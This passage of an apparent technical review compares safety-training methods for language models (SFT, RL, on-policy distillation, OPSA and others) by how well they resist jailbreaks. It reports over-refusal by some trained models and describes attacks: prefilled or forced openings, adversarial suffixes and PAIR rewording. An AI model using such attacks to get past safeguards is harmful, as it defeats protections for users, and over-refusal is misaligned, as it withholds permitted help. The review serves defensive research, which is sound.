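Anthropic used to recommend prefilling. In mid-2025, its developer documentation, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, presented the technique as a way to control an answer's format or keep a role-play character consistent. Its current models no longer allow it. A request that prefills the answer returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. The *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* adds that this small model rejects a prefilled answer even with its reasoning turned off, whereas Haiku 4.5 accepts one in that case.

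Tampering with the model's reasoning has become harder too. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can no longer edit the context around that reasoning during a conversation. This is meant to stop other developers from training their models on Claude's reasoning, so any protection against jailbreaks is a side effect. Anthropic has also restricted the settings that sampling attacks rely on. Its *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026 warn that setting the temperature can return an error on Haiku 5.5.

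The evidence for other providers is older. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, compared them in spring 2026. OpenAI's own interface blocked prefilling, while Google's cloud service accepted it for Gemini models, though either company may have changed its rules since. Kien Do also quotes an undated forum post in which an OpenAI engineer said that prefilling was so effective that it bypassed some of the company's safety training. The common programs for running open models locally accepted prefilled answers without any check.

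These blocks shrink $\mathcal{S}$ without changing $f_\theta$. The model is no better at recovering from a harmful opening, but outsiders can no longer place it directly in the worst states. Anthropic advises developers to put formatting instructions in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation. An attacker can also use the system prompt to ask for a compliant opening, but the model has to write that opening itself and can decline. On closed models with such a block, the remaining failures start from openings the model produces, which on-policy training can at least sample. On open models, whoever runs the model controls every token, so the maximum over prefixes still matters.

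### What exposure bias explains directly

Exposure bias applies most directly to random sampling and self-jailbreaking, where the model's own tokens lead it into states that its refusal training did not cover. However, reasoning training also made s1.1 more compliant before it generated any tokens, which is a simpler possible explanation even in these cases. For suffix attacks, exposure bias can explain what happens after the compliant opening but not why the suffix produced that opening.

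Researchers most often demonstrate weak recovery with prefilling, which is the attack that the theory covers least. The prefilled state never appears in written refusals, and it hardly ever appears in the rollouts of a model that refuses reliably. If RL makes a model more robust to prefilling, the model must mostly be generalising from the bad openings it sampled to those that an attacker supplies.

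## Whether reinforcement learning gives more robust refusal than supervised training

Three research groups have each trained one copy of a model with SFT and another with RL on the same prompts, then compared how well the copies refuse harmful requests. The RL copy was safer on average each time. Exposure bias would explain this, but so would several other differences between the two kinds of training. Only one group attacked both copies in a way that disrupts the start of the output, where exposure bias predicts the largest gap.

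### TARS

Kim and colleagues ran that experiment to test TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), their recipe for RL on a model that reasons before it answers. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and gave it a short round of SFT on about 3,600 samples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers. They then trained it further on 2,000 prompts, in five mixtures that ranged from 10% to 90% harmful. With the same prompts and a matched amount of computing, they compared four methods:

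| Method | What the model trains on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with reasoning | Eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt | None, since every response is a target |
| DPO with reasoning | Eight fixed responses per prompt, in four pairs | The reward picks the better response in each pair |
| RL with reasoning (TARS) | Eight rollouts per prompt | A reward for each rollout |
| RL without reasoning | Eight rollouts per prompt, answers only | The same reward |

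The TARS study tested the trained models on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, under four attacks. Two of these, including the adversarial suffix, search for text that makes the model under attack comply. The other two use a second model to reword the request. Averaged over the attacks, TARS gave the best trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and RL without reasoning beat SFT with reasoning. For SFT and DPO, raising the share of harmful prompts in training had little effect on safety.

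The results differed by attack, which the average does not show. SFT with reasoning was safer than RL without reasoning under the suffix attack, but less safe under PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request. Exposure bias predicts the opposite, since the suffix attack targets the first words of the output.

However, those two models differ in more than SFT and RL. Only one of them reasons, and the other had its own initial SFT, on answers alone. Reasoning matters a great deal under this attack. Kim and colleagues aimed the suffix at the start of the reasoning, because aiming it at the later answer would have taken too much computing. Their judge then read only the text after the marker that ends the reasoning, if the model wrote one. A reasoning model could therefore write a harmful answer where its reasoning should be, write the marker, refuse, and count as safe. A model without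 reasoning has no marker after which it can start again. The marker may also have the same effect as the one that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted into harmful answers.

### RL and SFT when both models reason

Comparing TARS to SFT with reasoning removes this problem. Kim and colleagues give detailed figures for the mixture that was half harmful. They call a response's format intact if it contains the end-of-reasoning marker and broken otherwise.

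| | TARS | SFT with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack: responses with intact format | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| Suffix attack: safety score, intact format | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| Suffix attack: safety score, broken format | 83.8% | 78.9% |
| PAIR: responses with intact format | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| PAIR: safety score, intact format | 94.5% | 73.0% |

Weighting the intact and broken responses by their shares gives overall safety scores of about 90% for TARS and 82% for SFT under the suffix attack, a gap of 8 points. Under PAIR, TARS scores about 94% and SFT scores between 69% and 74%, depending on how its few broken responses turned out, so the gap is at least 20 points. The RL model failed roughly 43% less often than SFT under the suffix attack and 80% less often under PAIR. These results contradict the prediction that RL's advantage would be largest when something disrupts the opening of a response,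 even when both models use reasoning.

The gap was smallest for broken responses under the suffix attack, where the SFT model gave a safe response almost as often as TARS, with a difference of 5 points. Some of these responses resemble a forced opening, because the model begins with compliant words and must then switch to a refusal in the same text. TARS sometimes did this right after offering a guide. This is weak evidence, though, because broken responses made up 31% of TARS's output and only 8% of the SFT model's, and the two groups may involve different requests.

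A more careful version of the exposure-bias account can fit the result. RL visits only the states that its training prompts lead to, so on this reading it helped most where the test resembled its training. Kim and colleagues drew their mixtures from 2,000 harmful prompts, 800 of which came from an automated search for disguised requests that worked against the model after its initial SFT. Rollouts on such prompts would often have begun with compliance, as they do under PAIR. None of the prompts came from a suffix search.

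The result also seems to count against the view that poor recognition of harm explains most jailbreaks, since on that view RL should have had little advantage on reworded requests. But RL may have improved recognition too. Kim and colleagues compared how the models internally represented suffix-attack prompts and harmless but suspicious-sounding ones, and found that TARS separated the two groups by the widest margin, even before it began reasoning. They measured this after compressing the representations to two dimensions, which can distort distances.

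A simpler explanation is that the SFT model's teacher, DeepSeek-R1, was poor at refusing harmful requests. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of R1 with instructions to check requests against safety policies. The model gave safe answers to only 70% of a set of PAIR prompts, about the same as the SFT model's score under PAIR, although the benchmarks and judges differ. Kim and colleagues partly addressed the problem of a poor teacher by sampling 16 responses per prompt from R1 and training on the eight with the highest reward, but SFT still fell well short of TARS.

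They also report that the SFT results depended more on the learning rate than on the examples or the amount of compute. The rates they list for this second round of SFT are three to ten times the rate they used in the first, so SFT might have compared better at a lower rate.

### Beyond SFT

Jia and colleagues compared the methods on two larger reasoning models from 2025. For SFT they used three existing sets of safety examples with reasoning. For RL they used the prompts from one of these, STAR-1, and a separate reward model scored the rollouts. They started RL from the released models, with no safety SFT first. Both safety benchmarks run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer:

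| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AttaQ | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

On the same prompts, RL beat SFT by 0.02 to 0.07. The choice of SFT data made a much larger difference, up to 0.39 between the best and worst sets. Comparing RL only with SafeChain would have greatly overstated RL's advantage. AIR-Bench also counts refusals, and none of the benchmarks in the experiment measures over-refusal, so a model that simply refused more often would score higher.

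The origin of the supervised text also seems to matter. STAR-1's reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, as did the training data of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. SFT on STAR-1 raised that model's AttaQ score by 0.39, but it raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, which has a different design and training history, by only 0.02. The STAR-1 text was also less predictable for Granite. Jia and colleagues suggest that this unfamiliarity limited what Granite learned, though Granite was also safer to begin with and so had less room to improve. Unfamiliar text cannot fully explain RL's advantage, because RL scored 0.07 higher than SFT on AIR-Bench even for the R1-distilled model.

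Jia and colleagues also made a measurement that comes close to testing recovery. They took reasoning that the original R1-distilled model had written on unsafe prompts, made the SFT and RL copies follow it word for word, and measured each model's uncertainty at words such as "wait" and "but". The average was 0.24 for the original, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. They take this as a sign that RL suppresses unsafe exploration, but a model with low uncertainty could be sure of either refusing or continuing to comply. They also did not test targeted attacks, so their experiment cannot show whether RL helps more when the opening is disrupted.

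### Answer-Then-Check

Cao and colleagues report the largest gap between SFT and RL. They trained models to use a format called Answer-Then-Check, in which the model summarises the answer it would give, checks the summary against safety policies, and then answers or refuses. The SFT version learned from about 80,000 written examples. The RL version used the same prompts without the written responses, and started from the original chat model with an instruction describing the format.

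These are the safety scores, in percent, on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Each is an average over the plain requests and seven kinds of attack, most of which reword or disguise the request:

| Judge | Llama-3.1-8B: original | SFT | RL | Qwen2.5-7B: original | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 50.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 98.4 |
| StrongREJECT's own (graded) | 58.3 | 91.6 | 98.3 | 45.0 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
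| HarmBench classifier | 65.3 | 95.8 | 99.6 | 53.0 | 95.5 | 99.3 |

Llama Guard also supplied the safety reward during RL, so the first row may favour the RL version. RL still scored higher with the other judges, but by less. Under PAIR, for example, RL led SFT on Llama by 27 points with Llama Guard as the judge and by 10 with the HarmBench classifier.

However, the two versions learned different behaviour. Each harmful SFT example contains the summary of a harmful answer, followed by a check and usually a refusal, so it is a kind of supervised recovery example. The RL reward required both the summary and the final answer to be safe, and the instruction also asked for a safe summary. On plain harmful requests, the summaries scored 61.5 out of 100 for safety in the SFT version and 99.5 in the RL version. In the earlier formula, SFT mainly raised $r$, how often the model turns back, while RL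 mainly lowered $q$, how often it starts badly. RL's higher scores are therefore weak evidence about whether it teaches recovery.

RL also trained the model on about 40 times as many responses as SFT. It made ten passes over the prompts with eight rollouts each time, for about 6.4 million responses, while SFT made two passes. But more supervised examples would probably not have closed the gap. On a smaller set of tests, Qwen scored 0.88 after SFT on 100 examples and only 0.94 after SFT on all 80,000.

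Part of the RL advantage may come from the model treating a disguise as a sign of harm. On harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, the RL version of Qwen refused 11.2% and the SFT version 1.6%. But on XSTest's harmless questions, the RL version refused less often than the SFT version.

Cao and colleagues tested only the SFT version against attacks on the start of the output. With an adversarial suffix, the original Qwen model responded safely to 58% of 50 requests and the SFT version to 98%, according to the HarmBench classifier. Adding text that imitated a completed safety check lowered the average score of the SFT version of Llama only from 96.3% to 92.7%. These results support using supervised recovery examples, but they cannot show which method protects better without the same tests on the RL version.

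### Deliberative Alignment and curated supervised data

Answer-Then-Check resembles Deliberative Alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to train models to reason about written safety policies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method as distilling safety reasoning from a model given the policies, then applying SFT followed by RL. It outperformed earlier methods, but that result doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RL.

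Other researchers have since studied the supervised part by itself. Cao and colleagues built an SFT-only imitation using their own 80,000 prompts, and it scored 84.7% and 95.5% under two rewording attacks. Their Answer-Then-Check models scored 89.8% and 96.8% after SFT, and 98.7% and 99.7% after RL. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that models trained on a stronger model's safety reasoning can keep unsafe behaviour from their base model after learning to reason like the teacher. This is consistent with the premise that a model returns to its old behaviour in situations the supervised data does not cover, although a weak student could also have copied its teacher imperfectly.

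Well-chosen supervised data can match ordinary RL. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compared existing methods on three sizes of R1-distilled model. These are the safety scores on 250 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak:

| Method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on STAR-1 | 85.6% | 89.6% | 92.8% |
| SFT on RealSafe-R1 data | 97.2% | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| RL with PPO | 92.8% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
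| RL with GRPO | 93.2% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| TARS | 87.6% | 78.0% | 97.6% |

The training data differed between methods, so the table cannot isolate the effect of RL. It does show that SFT can do at least as well as RL on reworded requests. However, the 7B version of RealSafe-R1 also refused an average of 65% of harmless prompts across three sets, compared with 35% for STAR-1.

Sun and colleagues also tested TARS and the two SFT methods under the two kinds of attack Kim and colleagues had compared. Under an adversarial suffix, TARS scored 84%, the same as STAR-1 and below RealSafe-R1's 89%. Under PAIR, TARS scored 96%, compared with 84% for STAR-1 and 94% for RealSafe-R1. Here too, the RL model did better relative to SFT against reworded requests than against an attack that targeted the opening of the response.

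### Which differences each experiment controls

Four differences between SFT and RL could explain the results without any appeal to exposure bias. The SFT answers usually come from another model. RL learns from graded failures as well as successes. It also draws on a reward model, which SFT does not need and which varies between experiments. Finally, most RL runs begin after some SFT, so the finished model owes part of its safety to supervised examples. The three matched comparisons deal with these differences, and with two features of the design, as follows:

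| | Kim and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT answers from another model | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Graded failures | Partly, through DPO | Partly, through preference training | Not controlled |
| Information from the reward model | Partly, by filtering the SFT answers | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Safety SFT before RL | Same for SFT and RL | None | None |
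| Amount of training | Matched | Not matched | Not matched |
| Attack on the start of the output | Both versions | Neither version | SFT version only |

The evidence that training on graded failures helps is mixed. Kim and colleagues trained a DPO model on better and worse responses ranked by the same reward as TARS, but it did not match TARS. Jia and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a method that trains on preferred and rejected reasoning from R2D-R1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.55 on AIR-Bench with this method, compared with 0.43 after SFT on the same dataset. This 0.12 gain exceeds RL's 0.07 lead over SFT on STAR-1, and the method did not sample from the model during training. Learning from failures could therefore account for an advantage as large as the one RL showed in their experiment.

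The reward model may matter less than it seems. When Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as the grader, the trained 7B model's average safety score fell only from 98.7% to 97.5%. RL worked with or without initial SFT, but SFT helped, which makes it harder to credit RL alone. After 20 steps of RL, the 1.5B model's average reward was 0.75 with a warm-up on 100 supervised examples and 0.42 without one. After 100 steps, it was 0.89 with the warm-up and 0.72 without.

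No matched comparison of RL and SFT controls for who wrote the answers, although a developer can do so by using the model's own answers for SFT. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta (2026) sampled several answers to each prompt from the model, found the prompts on which it most often failed, and used its safe answers to those prompts as SFT targets. This training caused over-refusal, which Gupta reduced by adding an equal number of harmless prompts framed like attacks. A model trained this way could be compared with one trained by RL from the same checkpoint, so that both learned from their own answers. If the two recovered equally well from forced openings, RL's advantage in earlier experiments probably came more from the source of the answers than from the reward.

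## Whether sampling from the model matters when the teacher is the same

Comparisons of SFT and RL cannot isolate the effect of sampling from the model. On-policy distillation comes closer, because it replaces the reward with a teacher's next-token distributions at every position of the student's own answer. A developer can keep the same teacher and change only whether the student trains on fixed answers written by the teacher or on fresh answers it samples itself. If exposure bias weakens refusal, training on fresh answers should make the student safer.

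### How a teacher corrects the student's own answers

In safety training, the teacher is often a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction $c$ in its prompt, such as an order to refuse. The student never sees $c$. The loss adds up the divergence between the two models along the student's answer:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

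As in DAgger, the learner supplies the states, so the loss covers what the student does after opening with "Sure".

This feedback can be much stronger than a reward. Suppose that after a compliant opening the student turns back with a probability of 1% and the teacher with a probability of 50%. The divergence above raises the student's log-odds of turning back with a strength of $0.50 - 0.01 = 0.49$, compared with an average of about 0.01 for RL with a yes-or-no reward, by the earlier calculation. Some methods use the reverse KL divergence, which puts the student's distribution first and gives a strength of about 0.045, still more than four times that of RL. In either direction, the feedback helps only if the student writes the compliant opening and the teacher knows how to recover from it.

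### The same teacher with fixed and fresh answers

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) developed the fixed-answer version in *ThinkSafe*, which is SFT on filtered refusals that a frozen copy of the model wrote. The copy is told only that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. For harmless prompts, it answers without any instruction.

This removes one difference that the comparisons of RL and SFT left open, because the SFT text no longer comes from another model. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the original model's answers that pass the filter, and $\pi^+$ the distribution of those that pass. For any distribution $\rho$ of acceptable answers,

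$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi^+).$$

Training on the model's own filtered answers therefore changes it less than training on another model's answers. The refusal instruction also increases the change somewhat on harmful prompts, but the model still assigns the resulting text high probability. Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity on this text was 1.55, compared with 7.35 on the DeepSeek-R1 text in STAR-1.

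Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B by on-policy distillation, with the same frozen teacher and refusal instruction. The safety figure in the table is the average of three harmful-answer rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

| Training | Answers | Feedback | Safety average | Reasoning score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| ThinkSafe | Fixed | Target tokens | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
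| ThinkSafe + KL | Fixed | Target tokens, with full distributions on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |
| On-policy distillation | Student's own | Full distributions | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | Student's own | Reward | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |

Fresh answers improved the safety average by less than one point and took twelve times as long. Fixed answers did better than fresh ones when the loss on harmless prompts used the teacher's full distributions. This is the closest available test of whether the source of the answers matters, and it gives exposure bias almost no support. However, it covers only one small model, and none of the benchmarks in the average makes the model start its answer with given words, which is where the effect should be largest.

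### OPSA

Fu and colleagues reached a more favourable result with OPSA, their version of on-policy distillation. Their loss has the form given above, although the main experiments average the two directions of KL divergence. On harmful prompts, $c$ tells the teacher to refuse. On harmless prompts, a different instruction tells it to answer helpfully and not to refuse.

They chose the refusal instruction from 30 candidates by its teacher flip rate. This is the share of harmful prompts that the frozen model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it:

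$$\mathrm{TFR}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,y(x_i)\text{ is unsafe and }y(c,x_i)\text{ is safe}\,\big],$$

where $y(\cdot)$ is the answer when the software always picks the most probable token. The winning instruction allows only a brief refusal and explicitly rules out partial help, safer versions and academic discussion.

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe on five reasoning models, using the same collection of 40,000 prompts. Each cell gives the ThinkSafe result first and the OPSA result second:

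| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% → 15.4% | 14.8% → 6.4% | 44.3 → 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% → 3.9% | 4.6% → 11.9% | 67.8 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% → 1.9% | 8.1% → 6.2% | 83.3 → 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% → 32.3% | 13.9% → 6.3% | 57.6 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% → 8.8% | 8.0% → 4.1% | 71.1 → 71.8 |

The abstract reports gains of 8.85 points for R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B on a composite of three harmfulness tests and two over-refusal tests. The composite includes no reasoning tests, although the abstract describes the gains as improvements in the trade-off between safety and reasoning. Fewer needless refusals account for about 60% of the gain on Qwen3-0.6B and a third of the gain on R1-Distill-1.5B. Only OPSA's teacher was instructed not to refuse harmless prompts, so that part of the gain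 may be unrelated to sampling.

The refusal instruction probably differed as well, since Fu and colleagues describe their ThinkSafe baseline as a faithful reproduction, and ThinkSafe's original instruction is much milder than OPSA's. In their own tests on Qwen3-0.6B, OPSA training gave a composite score of 64.2 with a mild instruction (flip rate 11%) and 84.4 with the strict one (flip rate 77.5%). Both runs used on-policy sampling, and the 20-point difference between them is nearly four times OPSA's lead over ThinkSafe on the same model. With the strict instruction, refusals on one set of harmless prompts also rose from 0.3% to 23.5%, although Fu and colleagues report that over-refusal does not increase with the flip rate.

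The two methods also differ in their loss. ThinkSafe raises the probability of one target token at each position, while OPSA matches the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback on the full distribution with feedback on only the sampled tokens, using on-policy sampling for both. Full distributions gave better safety and reasoning, so the loss alone could explain some of OPSA's advantage.

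Liu and colleagues also reran ThinkSafe and OPSA from the published code on three models. OPSA again gave fewer harmful answers than ThinkSafe, but it refused more harmless requests on all three models and scored lower on reasoning on two. The reduction in harmful answers is therefore the best-supported of OPSA's gains.

### Forced openings

Fu and colleagues did test forced openings, along with three attacks that change the prompt. These are attack success rates averaged over their five models:

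| Attack | Before training | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of the reasoning | 36.3% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 47.2% | 14.5% | 15.1% |
| Persuasive rewording | 16.4% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| PAIR | 42.8% | 21.8% | 22.0% |

OPSA reduced the success of forced openings by about 80% compared with ThinkSafe, and did so on every model, while the two methods had about the same average results under the other attacks. Exposure bias predicts this pattern, but Kim and colleagues had found the opposite when they compared RL with SFT.

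However, the test was mild. It started the model's reasoning with a single phrase, "Okay, let's provide clear instructions to assist the user". The phrase contains no harmful information, and a model might well write something like it without an attacker's help. The model then had thousands of tokens of reasoning to change course, and the judge saw only the final answer. Even in this test, most of the protection came from training on fixed answers, which removed 30 of the 36 percentage points.

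The result reversed under a harder attack on the opening. Liu and colleagues used an adversarial suffix designed to make Qwen3-4B start a harmful answer instead of its reasoning. On 100 harmful requests, the original model stayed safe 79% of the time, ThinkSafe 88% and OPSA only 63%. The gap between ThinkSafe and OPSA is too large to be due to chance. Under two attacks that reword the request, OPSA was safer than ThinkSafe by 3 and 6 percentage points.

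On-policy sampling alone does not cause this weakness, since EOPSA, the method Liu and colleagues propose, also samples from the student and stayed safe 83% of the time. OPSA may have made refusal depend heavily on the first steps of the reasoning, which the suffix attack replaces and the forced opening mostly leaves intact. Testing both attacks on the same models would help settle this.

### Better openings or learned recovery

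OPSA's training signal is strongest at the start of the output, where the teacher and the untrained student disagree most. OPSA could therefore have made models safer mainly by teaching them to start their responses differently. In the earlier formula, $q(1-r)^m$, this would lower $q$, the chance of a compliant opening, without raising $r$, the chance of turning back.

The forced-opening test is evidence against that explanation, because fixing the opening sets $q$ to 1. If $m = 40$, the average success rates imply that the chance of turning back at each token was about 2.5% before training, 6.6% after ThinkSafe and 10.3% after OPSA. The true values are probably lower, because the reasoning is much longer than 40 tokens, but their order would be the same. OPSA evidently improved recovery from a short, bland opening, but the test does not measure recovery from a long harmful passage.

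Liu and colleagues found that very short rollouts give most of the benefit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B by on-policy distillation and stopped the student's answers at different lengths. The original model was safe on 54.4% of harmful requests, on average over four benchmarks:

| Maximum length of rollouts | Safe answers after training |
|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 80.3% |
| 64 tokens | 83.3% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2% |
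| 512 tokens | 85.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 82.8% |

Stopping at 32 tokens still gave about 85% of the largest gain in the table. If the main problem were errors that build up over a long answer, cutting off the later states should have reduced the gain much more. The result is consistent with the model making a better decision at the start, although 32 tokens are also enough for it to practise turning back from a compliant first sentence.

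Later tokens may contribute little because the teacher often cannot recover from what the student has already written either. Liu and colleagues let the student start an answer, had the teacher finish it, and measured how often the result was safe, which they call the teacher rescue rate. At the start of training, this rate was below 75% when the student had written 256 tokens. The flip rate that Fu and colleagues use cannot detect this problem because it measures only what the teacher does from the first token.

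EOPSA therefore limits rollouts to the longest length at which the rescue rate is at least 75%. The limit was 128 tokens at first and rose to 1,024 after 50 training steps. The teacher was frozen, so its ability to rescue harmful answers had not changed. The limit rose because the student was writing safer openings by then, which left less to rescue.

EOPSA also leaves out most tokens in the rollouts it uses. Liu and colleagues sorted positions by the student's and teacher's most likely next words, then trained a separate model on each type of position. At some positions, the teacher would turn towards refusal with a word such as "but" or "wait" and the student would not. There was only one such position for every three answers, yet training on these alone raised the share of safe answers from 54.4% to 78.0%. This looks like direct evidence that models can learn to recover by training on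 their own rollouts.

However, training on punctuation and common words like "the" gave 75.6%, so the turning points were barely better than positions with no obvious connection to safety. The best type, at 89.3%, was positions where the teacher would start to examine the request but the student would carry on with the task, for example where the teacher would write "check" and the student would write "make". These results suggest that recognising the harm partway through matters more than learning a particular word for turning back.

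### Disguised requests

If a disguise works because the model does not recognise the request as harmful, sampling from the model should help little when both versions train on the same disguised prompts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tested a case of this kind. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that sees a plain harmful request, $x$, which it normally refuses. The student sees the same request in disguise, $\tilde{x}$, and writes an answer. For each token of that answer, training reduces on average the gap

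$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The student's log-probability for a token minus the teacher's, averaged over the tokens the student might sample, is the KL divergence KL(student || teacher). If the student starts writing a film scene about a phishing scam, the teacher scores each token as if the user had directly asked for a phishing script.

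In the offline version, the teacher answers the plain requests in advance, and SFT trains the student to give those answers to the disguised ones. The teacher, the prompts and the number of answers per prompt are the same in both versions. Both were trained on 100 harmful requests with disguises, and Han and colleagues tested them on 100 others. For a harder test, they used RL to train a separate attacking model against each version of three models, including gpt-oss-20b.

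The on-policy version resisted about 99% of these attacks. For the offline version, the abstract gives 87% as the defence rate, but the introduction gives 87% as the attacker's success rate, so the on-policy version was better by either about 12 points or about 86. In the same study, training against sycophancy reduced the rate at which models adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 11.2% offline and to 8.1% on-policy. The offline version also lowered mathematics scores by 28 points in one case, while the on-policy version largely avoided this loss.

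This is stronger support for on-policy sampling than ThinkSafe provides, and it is hard to explain by recognition alone. Early in training, a student that fails to recognise the disguise will write compliant openings, which the teacher can correct at the next token. But the on-policy version also trains on new text at every step, while the offline version repeats a fixed set of answers to only 100 requests, which makes memorisation more likely. The teacher's corrections may also become less reliable after the opening, since models that refuse a plain request often continue a harmful answer that has already begun.

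Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, gave the teacher a written safety policy and trained the student on its own answers. The teacher here was a slowly updated average of the student. They compared this with SFT on safe answers to policy-based requests and with GRPO using a reward model that had access to the policy. The attack success rates are averages over four benchmarks, and the second figure is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model fully answered:

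| Model | SFT | GRPO | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.6% / 73.2% | 5.6% / 79.4% | 4.7% / 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% / 81.6% | 7.5% / 82.0% | 7.0% / 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.7% / 80.0% | 3.5% / 86.2% | 3.0% / 90.4% |

PolicyAlign had the lowest average attack success rate by a small margin, and its advantage on harmless requests was much larger. But the SFT answers came from another, stronger model, so the experiment does not hold the teacher fixed.

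The choice of prompts also had a large effect. PolicyAlign keeps the prompts on which the policy most changes the model's behaviour. When Wu and colleagues chose prompts at random for Qwen2.5-7B, the defence rate on WildJailbreak fell from 87.6% to 74.1%. SFT achieved 86.3% in the main comparison, so on-policy distillation needed the prompt selection to beat it.

### Feedback on every token and the credit due to RL

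In the Qwen3-0.6B experiment by Lee and colleagues, on-policy distillation had a safety average of 28.9 and GRPO had 37.0. Both methods sample from the student, so sampling cannot explain the eight-point gap. Fu and colleagues cite *ThinkSafe* as evidence that feedback on every token works better for safety than GRPO's sparse rewards. However, the teacher had an advantage because its refusal instruction appeared only on harmful prompts, which identified the requests to refuse. GRPO's student had to learn this from a classifier's output on its finished answers.

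ThinkSafe also beat GRPO, without any fresh sampling. In the earlier comparisons, RL produced safer models than SFT on text from other models. This result raises the possibility that the source of the text put SFT at a disadvantage. If so, RL and on-policy sampling explain less of the difference in safety than those comparisons suggested.

The reruns by Liu and colleagues point the other way. Each cell gives the average share of safe answers to harmful requests, followed by the over-refusal rate:

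| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 79.5% / 2.6% | 93.0% / 2.8% | 70.4% / 4.2% |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 83.5% / 6.8% | 94.2% / 4.0% | 75.6% / 5.4% |
| GRPO | 83.7% / 13.4% | 95.1% / 7.4% | 85.4% / 8.2% |
| OPSA | 88.7% / 10.6% | 96.7% / 6.4% | 93.4% / 12.6% |

Here GRPO was safer than ThinkSafe on all three models, though it also refused more harmless requests. The two groups used different rewards, models and training settings, so it remains unclear whether sparse rewards or token-level feedback works better. On the R1-distilled model, GRPO led basic on-policy distillation by 10 points. OPSA led GRPO by 8 points, but it used its own teacher instructions and far more training data. All three methods sampled from the student, yet the gaps between them were larger than the gap between basic on-policy distillation and ThinkSafe.

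## What reinforcement learning adds when it starts from harmful reasoning

Ordinary RL and on-policy distillation can correct a compliant opening only if the model happens to write one. A developer can avoid this limit by starting rollouts in the middle of harmful reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first posted October 2025, revised August 2026) does this with a method called RECAP, which resembles a practical version of the recovery penalty that Young proposed in theory.

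### Models follow the reasoning they are given

Peng and colleagues first measured how much a reasoning model depends on the way its reasoning begins. They used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning smaller models trained to imitate its text, and one model with a different history, Qwen3-4B. For each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, they inserted the first 200 words of another model's reasoning and let the model continue. These are the safety scores for the final answers, in percent:

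| Start of the reasoning | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-32B | Qwen3-4B |
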